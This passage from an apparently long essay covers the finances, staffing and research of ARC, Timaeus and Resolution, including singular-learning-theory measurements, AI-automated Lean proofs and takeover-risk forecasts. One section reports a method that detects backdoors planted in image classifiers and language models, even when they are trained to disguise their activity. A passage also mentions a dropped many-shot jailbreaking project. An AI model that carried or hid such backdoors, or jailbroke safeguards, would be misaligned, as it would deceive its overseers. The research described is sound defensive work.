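Ji and colleagues' other results are less favourable. The Fisher trace, a measure of ordinary curvature that statisticians have long used, tracked changes in a component's importance during training with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A simpler measure, how much the model's predictions shift when researchers make a component's output slightly stronger or weaker, had a correlation of 0.97 with the damage from removing the component. Once they accounted for that measure, the Fisher trace added almost nothing.

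They also measured how much of the coefficient estimate goes beyond curvature, which is where singular learning theory should make a difference. The share was about 0.03% at a typical setting, as long as the random draws stayed close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's predictions. At its usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its normal size and changed those predictions. With a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected little except the pull. Many estimates for large models may therefore describe a broad region around the network rather than the particular solution that the theory is about.

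However, the wide-ranging sampler's estimates correlated with the model's progress in learning how far back the last unclosed bracket was (a correlation of 0.46), and none of the strictly local measurements did. The sampler may therefore be measuring something useful, even if it isn't quite what the theorems describe. Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task, so results may differ for others.

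### Detecting backdoors

The most direct safety test of these tools is on mechanistic anomaly detection, the problem that ARC posed in 2022. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Hugo Lyons Keenan and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne, where some of Timaeus's collaborators also work, apply Bayesian influence functions to this problem. They start with a small set of inputs on which they trust the model, disturb the weights at random, and record how the loss on each input changes. They do the same for a new input, treating the model's own answer as correct. If the new input's loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted inputs, the model probably reached its answer in an unusual way.

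On a standard benchmark for defences against backdoors planted in image classifiers, with seven kinds of attack and four datasets, the method scored 0.93 on average, against 0.83 for the next best defence. In language models, it gave a backdoored input a more suspicious score than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when an attacker had trained the model to disguise its internal activity. Preliminary evidence suggests that the method can also flag images designed to fool a classifier.

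The new method beat strong baselines on a problem people care about. It is less clear how much credit belongs to singular learning theory, because the researchers explain their success with ordinary curvature. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour alone, so it ends up in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. A corrected version of the classical influence function would rest on the same principle. The researchers used planted backdoors because they couldn't readily obtain models that had learned to deceive on their own.

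## Staff and funding

ARC's theory team and Timaeus each had about five to eight full-time people in 2024. ARC as a whole was much bigger for a while because it also employed the team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team accounts for most of the hiring and spending in ARC's tax returns, so the totals greatly overstate what the theory work cost.

### ARC's growth and the METR spin-off

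Christiano started ARC alone in 2021, and it had 8 employees by the end of 2022, according to Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists 28 employees for 2023. Siviq, a website that reproduces data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists 38 for 2024. The tax form counts everyone on the payroll at any time during the year, so the 2024 figure includes people who left that spring.

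The theory programme accounted for little of this growth. It hired two people and hosted five visiting researchers in 2023, then hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors in 2024. ARC's return for 2024 lists five theory researchers among its best-paid staff: Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman, David Matolcsi, Mark Xu and Victor Lecomte. Neyman and Lecomte trained in theoretical computer science, the field closest to ARC's conjectures about algorithms.

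Elizabeth Barnes led the evaluations team, which tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. The team, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), finished separating from ARC in May 2024. The two organisations shared some staff costs that year. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists Barnes's pay as $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from a related organisation, presumably ARC. Kyle Scott was treasurer of both. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, more than four times as much as ARC's theory programme.

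### Changes of leadership

Christiano left in 2024 too. In April the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Hilton, until then a researcher, took over as ARC's executive director without a raise, according to ARC's tax return.

With Hilton in charge instead of its founder, ARC published the language model experiments, adopted the matching sampling principle, developed the algorithms for random networks and opened its public contest. Matolcsi left in January 2025, which reduced the full-time research staff by perhaps a sixth.

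When Christiano came back as executive director in August 2026, Hilton stayed as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that he would spend the next six months mainly on the research agenda and that ARC would probably grow rapidly. He was looking for a chief of staff to handle hiring, operations and fundraising, and for an "automation lead", an engineer who would build tools so that language models could do more of the research. He planned to hire more researchers within a few months.

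Christiano also works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the institute he joined in 2024 is now called, and advises governments and AI developers. On 9 September, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

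The seat could help ARC, since a frontier developer would have to adopt its methods for them to matter. It also creates a conflict of interest, because ARC wants to find out whether models like OpenAI's are safe, and its head now shares responsibility for their safety. I doubt this affects the mathematics, because anyone can check a proof.

 

It matters more for any judgement ARC might make about a particular company's models. The more likely drawback is the loss of Christiano's time, which matters because he thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years.

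### ARC's accounts

ARC files its tax returns under employer identification number 86-3605182. Data from the 2024 return confirm its revenue for all four years and its spending for 2023 and 2024. The 2021 spending figure comes from Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | about $1,425,000 | 8 |
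| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | 28 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | 38 |

Intellispect rounds the 2022 spending to $1.4 million, and the other years give a closer figure. ARC ended 2021 with net assets of $322,298 and 2022 with $3,363,150. The difference is what it took in during 2022 minus what it spent, so it spent

$$4{,}466{,}022 - (3{,}363{,}150 - 322{,}298) = 1{,}425{,}170 \text{ dollars.}$$

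If ARC paid all $274,000 of its prizes for eliciting latent knowledge that year, they made up nearly a fifth of its spending.

The 2024 total looks like a year of expansion, but about half of it was money that ARC handed to METR:

| ARC's spending in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Theory | $1,880,951 |
| Evaluations, before the separation | $2,085,647 |
| Grant to METR | $4,553,935 |
| Management and fundraising | $533,650 |

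The grant consisted of $4,477,169 in cash and $76,766 in other assistance. Theory made up 21% of the total. ARC finished the year with about $3.2 million in cash, enough to run the theory team for roughly a year and a half at its 2024 cost.

### Who paid for ARC

The public versions of ARC's returns omit donors' names, but some funders have published their grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists two grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and the Longtermism Fund (2023) record grants to the evaluations team. Cause IQ also lists money from Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures.

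| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Not given | $1,500,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2023 | $3,247,000 | Evaluations |
| Founders Pledge | Not given | $1,846,000 | Evaluations |
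| Longtermism Fund | August 2023 | $220,000 | Evaluations |

Cause IQ also lists $1.25 million from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. This is almost certainly the November 2022 grant, listed under the foundation's name. Other entries might overlap, because donors often pay through intermediaries.

The listed grants total $8.3 million, about 41% of the $20.2 million that ARC received from 2021 to 2024. Funders reserved $5.3 million of the $8.3 million for evaluations. None of the listed grants was specifically for theory, so ARC had to fund that work from general support and from donors whose names aren't public.

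ARC's newer funding includes a grant from the Alignment Project, a UK government-led fund that helped pay for the research on random networks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, but the institute doesn't give ARC's amount there. OpenAI is one of the fund's backers, so ARC had an indirect financial link to the company before Christiano joined its board.

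### Timaeus's staff and money

Timaeus began as a six-month research project. At its launch, it named Daniel Murfet as research director, Jesse Hoogland as executive director and Stan van Wingerden as head of operations and finances. Hoogland and van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics, and Hoogland had co-founded a health technology company.

Timaeus had six people in early 2024 and the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff later that year. As its experiments grew, it recruited more engineers, and van Wingerden became director of engineering. An advertisement from Timaeus (2025) offered research engineers $70,000 to $140,000 a year to help scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. Applicants didn't need to know singular learning theory in depth. By January 2026, Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles* listed hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne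 and London and offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour. Timaeus grew considerably before it merged into Resolution, but its final headcount isn't public.

The first research money came in August 2023, when grantmakers on the funding platform Manifund gave $143,000. Manifund (2026) reports that Hoogland credits this money with letting the team start months earlier. Later that year Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave about $455,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 of this as given through the fund and $29,400 through a related programme, Lightspeed Grants.

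By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000, including money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It then asked for another $670,000 in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* and received $80,680, or 12%. The request covered four projects on practical safety problems:

- **Evaluations based on understanding a model.** Timaeus worked on this but never published the main project. Some of the ideas went into a paper on how far models can be compressed, which the UK AI Security Institute funded.
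- **A backdoor detector.** Timaeus didn't build one. Other researchers later did, using Bayesian influence functions.
- **Simplicity and deceptive alignment.** This became the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, and the applied work continued in *Patterning*.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking**, which uses a long prompt full of examples to overcome a model's safety training. Timaeus dropped this project.

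Hoogland attributes the result partly to the missing money and partly to changes of priority. Timaeus received larger grants in 2025. Manifund reports $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants in January 2025 that total $1,557,000, which probably correspond to the smaller figure. Manifund is the only source for the $2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a further $276,000 from Tallinn, of which $206,000 depended on Timaeus raising matching donations. Timaeus also received grants from the UK AI Security Institute, but Hoogland doesn't give the amounts.

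### What a year of research cost

For ARC, the best year to use is 2024. The theory programme's direct cost was $1.88 million, and it used some share of management and fundraising. Dividing those costs between theory and evaluations in proportion to their own spending gives

$$1.88 + 0.53 \times \frac{1.88}{1.88 + 2.09} \approx 2.1 \text{ million dollars.}$$

ARC also received $455,279 in donated services and facilities, which the spending total leaves out. Counting all of that and all the management costs as theory spending would bring the figure to $2.9 million. Divided among five to eight full-time researchers, the central estimate is about $270,000 to $430,000 each. The visitors did some of the work, so the cost per person-year of research was probably lower.

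Estimates for the earlier years are rougher. ARC spent $0.15 million in total in 2021 and $1.4 million in 2022, so theory cost at most that much in those years. If theory cost $1 million to $2 million in 2023, when the team was smaller than in 2024, it cost very roughly $4 million to $6 million from 2021 to 2024.

Timaeus was cheaper. Its 2024 request budgeted $670,000 for eight months of work by the equivalent of 5.2 full-time people:

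$$\frac{670{,}000 \times 12/8}{5.2} \approx 193{,}000 \text{ dollars per person per year.}$$

That includes computing, travel and a financial buffer. Timaeus's actual budget was tighter. It expected its $800,000 to last from October 2023 to the end of 2024, which is $640,000 a year, or a little over $100,000 per person for a team of six. Some collaborators had university salaries, so this understates the full cost of the research.

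Spending rose after that, but it is unclear by how much. Over the 18 months before the merger, Timaeus spent about $1 million a year if it spent only the $1.56 million that Good Ventures records. If it also spent the $2 million grant and all of Tallinn's 2025 money, it spent about $2.6 million a year. The unknown government grants would raise these figures, and any money left over at the merger would lower them.

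Pay explains much of the difference between the two organisations. ARC paid its five listed theory researchers between $137,366 and $328,284 in 2024, while Timaeus advertised engineering jobs at up to $140,000 in 2025. ARC was competing for people who could work at AI companies in the Bay Area, and Timaeus recruited remotely.

### Reliance on a few funders and researchers

Timaeus's known funding totals about $4.7 million, excluding the government grants. Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of it and Tallinn at least 15%. Even excluding the $2 million grant that only Manifund reports, Coefficient Giving supplied more than half of the remainder. If either funder had withdrawn, Timaeus would have had to shrink or quickly find a replacement.

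ARC's dependence is harder to measure. Its tax return adds up the amounts that large private donors each gave beyond 2% of its total support. This excess was $5.1 million, a quarter of everything ARC had received. The figure leaves out grants from public charities such as Founders Pledge, so the concentration was probably greater. When METR spun off, ARC lost the programme that had attracted most of the known earmarked money.

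A gap between grants is dangerous for a nonprofit with few funders. Manifund uses the term "funder chicken" for when each funder waits for another to pay first. Timaeus had about six months of money left when it made its unsuccessful 2024 request, and the first large grant didn't arrive until January 2025.

Funders and researchers in this field also know each other well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, served as an unpaid officer of ARC. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and sits on METR's board, supported Timaeus's 2024 request. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared offices. The UK AI Security Institute funded Timaeus, and some of the institute's researchers then founded Resolution with Timaeus's leaders. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. These people are among the few who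 can follow the work closely, but their support is weaker evidence of its quality than support from people without these ties would be.

Each programme also depends on one senior researcher. Christiano conceived ARC's plan, which Matolcsi never fully understood even after more than a year on the team. Still, the theorems and algorithms from Hilton's years show that others could continue at least part of it. Timaeus never had a comparable test, because Murfet, who proposed its agenda and was senior author on many of its papers, still supervised its research scientists in 2026.

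## Computing needs and the move to larger organisations

Both programmes could work on small budgets partly because the networks they studied were small. ARC used far more computing to check its estimates than to make them. For example, to find the true probabilities of rare outputs, Wu and Hilton needed 65,536 times as many runs of a language model as each of their estimation methods could use.

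ARC's later work on random networks also needed true averages for comparison. One run of a network with 12 hidden layers of 256 neurons takes about 1.6 million additions and multiplications, and ARC ran each network on about 17 billion inputs:

$$2 \times 12 \times 256^2 \times 1.7 \times 10^{10} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations.}$$

A graphics processor that performs $10^{13}$ operations a second would finish one of ARC's checks in about 45 minutes and could repeat it for a thousand networks in a month. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens would therefore take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly two billion times as many as one of ARC's checks.

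ARC's published work has used little compute, but its plan would need much more. ARC wants to build an explanation of a model while the model trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. Doing that for a frontier model would take a frontier developer's hardware.

Timaeus needed more computing because it measured the same network repeatedly. In its regression experiments, one estimate of the learning coefficient took 32,000 steps. At that rate, measuring a network at 100 points during training would take 3.2 million steps. By comparison, Timaeus trained its 3-million-parameter language model in 50,000 steps. Tests of cause and effect required still more computing because they involved training many networks. Kreer and colleagues, for example, retrained an image classifier 100 times to check their influence functions.

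For larger models, Timaeus mostly used Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI had already trained. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 2.8 billion parameters takes up 5.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on one processor. In 2025, Timaeus was recruiting engineers to scale its work to models with 100 billion parameters. The weights alone of a model that size take up 200 gigabytes, more than one B200 processor can hold.

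So Timaeus was "low-compute" by the standards of an AI company, but a lack of computing power still limited what it could find out. Kreer and colleagues, for instance, didn't have the computing resources to retrain the 2.8-billion-parameter model to check their results. Resolution credits Timaeus with connecting pure theory to "practical applications at billion-parameter scale". Its tools do run at that scale, but Timaeus's most convincing application, changing which algorithm a network learns for brackets, used much smaller networks.

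### From processors to tokens

AI companies charge by the token for a model's input and output text. A theory group that uses AI agents can therefore spend heavily on computing without owning hardware or training a large model. Resolution plans to buy tokens for partly automated reasoning, and to buy graphics processors for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs".

Its formalisation of resolution of singularities, published in October 2026, gives an idea of what the tokens buy. Resolution rewrote the proof of Hironaka's theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The process, as Clark describes it, was:

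1. A researcher worked with AI agents to write two plans, an outline that people could follow and a 112-page version that broke the published mathematics into very small steps.
2. The researcher handed the detailed plan to a coordinating agent, which started other agents as it needed them.
3. Some of those agents worked out mathematics in ordinary notation, some wrote Lean, and others checked that the project was on track.

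This took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read on the order of 100 billion tokens and wrote about 300 million, at an estimated cost of $135,000, or about $1.35 per million tokens. They read far more than they wrote because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at each step. About 90% of the tokens they read came from a cache of text the model had already processed, which costs less to reuse than to process again.

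For a small nonprofit, $135,000 is a lot of money. It is more than the $80,680 that Timaeus raised through its 2024 funding request, and at the rate in that request it would have paid for about eight months of one person's work. But it is very little for a formal proof of a major theorem. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) recalls that in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just received about £934,000 for a five-year project on Fermat's last theorem. That project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s. An AI system from Anthropic formalised the theorem in September 2026.

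Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, records the cost of two smaller AI formalisations from earlier in 2026:

| Theorem | Time | Lines of Lean | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady states of a plasma | 10 days | 10,445 | $6,300 | $0.60 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 35 days | 5,061 | $15,000 | $2.96 |
| Resolution of singularities | about a week | about 600,000 | $135,000 | $0.23 |

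Line count is a crude measure, since a long-winded proof has more lines. Still, the agents produced far more checked mathematics per week in the autumn than in the spring.

Work like this doesn't require a large organisation. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalised several research results in two or three weeks, including theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Individual results took 36 to 48 hours to formalise and came to 208,000 to 414,000 lines.

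In December, Bhatt and Kollár released 4.5 million lines of Lean code from a person who wished to remain anonymous (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code proves resolution of singularities for number systems of positive and mixed characteristic, which Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover. Singular learning theory uses the real numbers, so it doesn't need those cases. The sender may have had a great deal of money or help, but the proof didn't come from Resolution, the organisation named partly after the theorem.

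The formalisation didn't establish a new theorem, so its value to alignment depends on what Resolution builds with it. Clark quotes Resolution as saying it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. Resolution also hopes to use it to understand sampling better, which would address a weakness, since nobody can yet explain why local sampling gives accurate learning coefficients. A formal library is also useful only if people and agents can build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a coordinated effort but warn that a careless rush would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

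### Which research can AI do?

Resolution argues that theory is easier to automate than experiments, because a proof gives a clear signal that an agent has made progress. The argument has some merit. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The Manifund project *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* makes the same case for interpretability. It proposes that every proof an agent writes should have to pass Lean's checks, because long derivations accumulate subtle errors that human readers miss.

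But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what it should, and Xena recommends specific tests for AI-written code. A theorem about neural networks also needs the right assumptions. Resolution acknowledges that its theories will be "toy" ones, so experiments could always add confidence, even after a formal proof.

Experiments may be the easier part to automate. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls experiments the most obvious fit for current AI and puts theoretical work in a separate category, with work that depends on judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence. In that study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception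 and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

Public benchmarks already measured those faults. Chen and colleagues contrast the faults with problems that are hard to supervise, and give eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original problem, as an example. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that people judging an automated researcher's work on such problems can miss its errors.

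Whether a problem is well defined probably matters most for ARC and Timaeus, in both theoretical and experimental work. Agents can already prove a precise conjecture or lower a measured error. It is less clear that they can decide what "mechanistic" should mean or find the right way to describe the structure that training adds to a network, and ARC's agenda depends on both. Resolution acknowledges this difficulty and says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

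ARC has many well-defined problems. Winer of ARC calls the search for better estimators "extremely parallelizable", since one person can work on transformers while another works on Turing machines. The contest was an early trial of this, and contestants were free to use language models. Christiano is looking for an automation lead to take this further. On its hiring page, though, ARC only invites "automation engineers" to express interest, and it has no firm timeline for whether or when it would hire one.

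Whoever gets the job will be preparing for AI to do more than write estimators. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution during a period of very rapid AI progress.

### The founding of Resolution

People from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined to form Resolution in June 2026. Its seven founders were Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute. Irving, who leads the research, was the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other researchers from both groups joined the founders. The organisation is based in Berkeley, and some staff work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

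They first called it Sequent. Two weeks after the launch they announced a new name, Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company called Sequent about a month before them. Resolution is also the name of a method of proof in logic.

The founders aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if automated research went well. Coefficient Giving granted them $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing they need. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

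The grant is about 34 times Timaeus's total known funding. At ARC's 2024 cost per theory researcher, 40 to 80 people would cost very roughly $11 million to $34 million a year, so the base funding alone could support them for at least three years, excluding computing. The conditional $52 million would cover about 385 projects the size of the October formalisation.

Resolution has a federated structure, meant to preserve the focus and distinct cultures of small teams. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each has substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own area. The possible areas include learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments (ARC's field) and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. The final list depends on which directors join.

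An agent foundations team later joined Resolution. Researchers in this field look for a general theory of minds, including how minds form concepts and what happens when they modify themselves. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are continuing the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started much of this research, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

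Gillen's team is a test of how much independence the structure allows, because he doesn't fully share the organisation's strategy. He isn't sure how much AI will speed up his team's work. He also worried that a group devoted to automating research might end up making AI more capable. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid that, but he writes that joining doesn't mean his team endorses everything else Resolution does.

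### Why build a larger organisation?

Resolution's main scientific argument is that progress in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, singular learning theory might show when during training it is easiest to influence a model, but it can't determine what the model should learn, which scalable oversight could supply. Learning theory might also help scalable oversight. In debate, a scalable oversight method, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges them. A theorem might show that the best debate strategies are safe, but it would be little use if training never led to those strategies. Learning theory might show whether it does.

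The founders think such exchanges have to be frequent. If separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get only six rounds. But the founders' best example is their own collaboration, which took place while Timaeus and the institute were still separate. Outsiders have also contributed to both programmes without joining them. Larsson, at Carnegie Mellon, proved the most relevant theorem about noisy gradient descent, and Ji and colleagues, in Los Angeles, tested Timaeus's measurements. Winer thinks ARC's problems are good ones to hand out to academics. A shared office probably matters most for half-formed ideas, which are hard to turn into a well-defined problem for a stranger.

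Resolution also expects developers to keep their best models from the public for long periods, and to share them only with organisations that have strong security. Larger organisations have a clear advantage here, because much of the cost of security is fixed. For example, a security team that cost $1.5 million a year could have used up more than half of Timaeus's budget just before the merger, but would take only about 1% of Resolution's grant. Size may not decide who gets access, though. ARC's evaluations team tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, when ARC had at most 28 employees. Some developers may also refuse access to any outsider, as Resolution acknowledges.

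The case for sharing engineers is weaker than it was a year or two ago. Resolution describes much of the work as mundane tasks, such as writing prompts for coding agents and having one company's model check another's. The October formalisation needed little special software beyond the plan and some instructions saved from earlier projects. Armstrong's results suggest that small groups can manage this too. The case is stronger for experiments on large models. Timaeus never learned to tune its sampler reliably for language models, and a larger engineering team might have helped.

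Money is the most convincing reason for the merger, though it concerns funders more than research. Resolution argued that one large organisation could raise more than several small ones, and the grant supported this. Timaeus had once struggled to raise $670,000, and its leaders received $160 million as part of a bigger group. But the merger didn't reduce their dependence on one funder. Coefficient Giving had supplied about three-quarters of Timaeus's known funding, and it was Resolution's only funder at the start.

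Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies so that it could speak freely if it found that alignment was too hard. "We might need to yell," its founders wrote. They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few ideas. But an automated theory group buys much of its research capacity from those same companies, and may need their permission to use the best models. Resolution also expects new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing. Accepting any of it could make criticising those companies more awkward.

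### What growth could cost

Few people have the experience to lead alignment research, and Resolution concedes that it may take them from other groups. It also has a fundraising advantage over smaller organisations, but it says it will urge funders to support them, and it may pass on some money itself.

Younger researchers could also lose out, because Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Resolution admits that this could harm them and considers the effect unwelcome, because healthy fields get many of their new ideas from contact between generations. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since Holness-Tofts is listed as a mentor by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later. ARC already takes visiting researchers all year, usually for 10 weeks, and most of its team started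 that way.

Even a well-funded group might not automate research quickly enough. Resolution's founders wrote that they weren't confident of doing so, even if the AI systems they used weren't secretly working against them. Models make mistakes, and the hardest to catch come from poor judgement about which question to pursue. The founders hope that having several research areas in one organisation will help, because one team might notice a problem that another has missed.

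In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is probably out of reach for current human institutions or anything much like them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Gillen's doubts are mainly about timing. Resolution aims to have its 40 to 80 staff by about mid-2028, and Christiano thinks that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist well before then. If superintelligence comes soon, Gillen thinks his team's research and most other AI safety work are unlikely to be very useful. He thinks delaying or stopping the race to build it is generally a higher priority than the technical work he joined Resolution to do.

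## How funders, critics and other researchers judge the work

Almost everyone who has published a detailed opinion of ARC or Timaeus has worked for or funded one of them, or runs their own research programme. These are also the people who have read the mathematics, so their opinions are useful, but it helps to know how each of them might be biased.

### Christiano's odds

The most specific forecast comes from the head of ARC, in a post that also advertised jobs there. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He would count the goals as reached if:

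1. ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.
2. The methods also work on models trained on real-world data, where ARC has to separate what a model learned about the world from what its own machinery does.
3. The resulting estimates are as good as ARC wants, even on questions that sampling can't answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

ARC is far from the first of these. Christiano told a reader that explaining even the tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

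He also estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%, a relative reduction of 2%. One can work out roughly what this implies. If success would remove a fraction $r$ of the risk, and ARC's present work raises the chance of success by $\Delta p$, then

$$r\,\Delta p \lesssim 0.02.$$

The product could be smaller than 0.02 because Christiano's figure includes some lesser benefits. If success would halve the risk, ARC's current work adds at most four percentage points to the chance of success. The other six points or so would exist without that work, presumably because ARC or somebody else could take up the problem later. If all ten points came from the current work, success would remove only a fifth of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it would cut the risk "by a lot".

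Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were this promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. At 2% each, about 35 such projects with independent effects would halve the risk.

Nobody can check a figure like 19.6%. A 10% chance of success is a mildly reassuring estimate from someone recruiting for the project, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on his judgement that success would transform alignment. He writes that this shouldn't be obvious to readers, and that his confidence comes from having thought about alignment for a very long time. His forecast about failure is more useful to outsiders, because it comes with dates. If ARC's bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He also says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale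 as well as training does.

Christiano gave one of the better arguments against his own project while answering comments. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods "break down", meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, but he thinks AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. A technical person could help in those cases by improving the existing methods and how they are used. ARC's research is mostly meant as a backup for the minority of cases in which that isn't enough.

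One commenter thought he was too generous to existing methods, and that no technique in current use had a real chance of scaling. If that is right, a fallback is more valuable, but ARC is no more likely to be able to provide one.

### A former colleague and the founders of Resolution

David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, has less reason to be optimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower, for technical reasons he explains in the series. He thought his former colleagues would do something else with their careers if they agreed with him. The higher figure therefore comes from people who stayed partly because they believed it, and his lower one may be skewed in a similar way because he left.

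Matolcsi thought ARC might find a useful by-product similar to sparse autoencoders, which came out of the broader effort to reverse-engineer networks. He doesn't think that chance justifies following a plan that is very unlikely to work. But he also thinks it would be unfair to mark ARC down for having a plan, since most interpretability researchers have no specific account of how their work will solve alignment. He would judge ARC's results by the standards people apply to other interpretability research.

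Matolcsi judged the plan as it stood when he left. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers had become bolder, less ambiguous and easier to prove wrong, which he thought was good because ARC would succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it. ARC's best-informed critic therefore hasn't assessed the current plan, including the move to a single explanation of everything a network has learned.

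Resolution's founders judged the whole field more harshly, saying that no theory nonprofit had yet affected frontier deep learning. One example of a developer training a frontier model differently because of ARC's or Timaeus's work would refute this claim, but no developer has publicly described one.

### What grants show

A repeat grant is better evidence than a first one, because the funder has usually seen some results by then. Coefficient Giving supported Timaeus in 2025 and then gave far more to the organisation that Timaeus's leaders helped to found, so it evidently liked what it had seen. But nobody has measured how much Timaeus's research reduces the risk from AI, so the funder was judging the same papers and people as everyone else. The second grant also paid for things Timaeus hadn't offered, such as Irving's leadership and a plan to automate research.

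The absence of a grant is also hard to interpret. A commenter on Manifund's account of Timaeus recalled grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund saying they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to pay for it. If so, the fund might turn down a project because it looks promising enough for Coefficient Giving to support.

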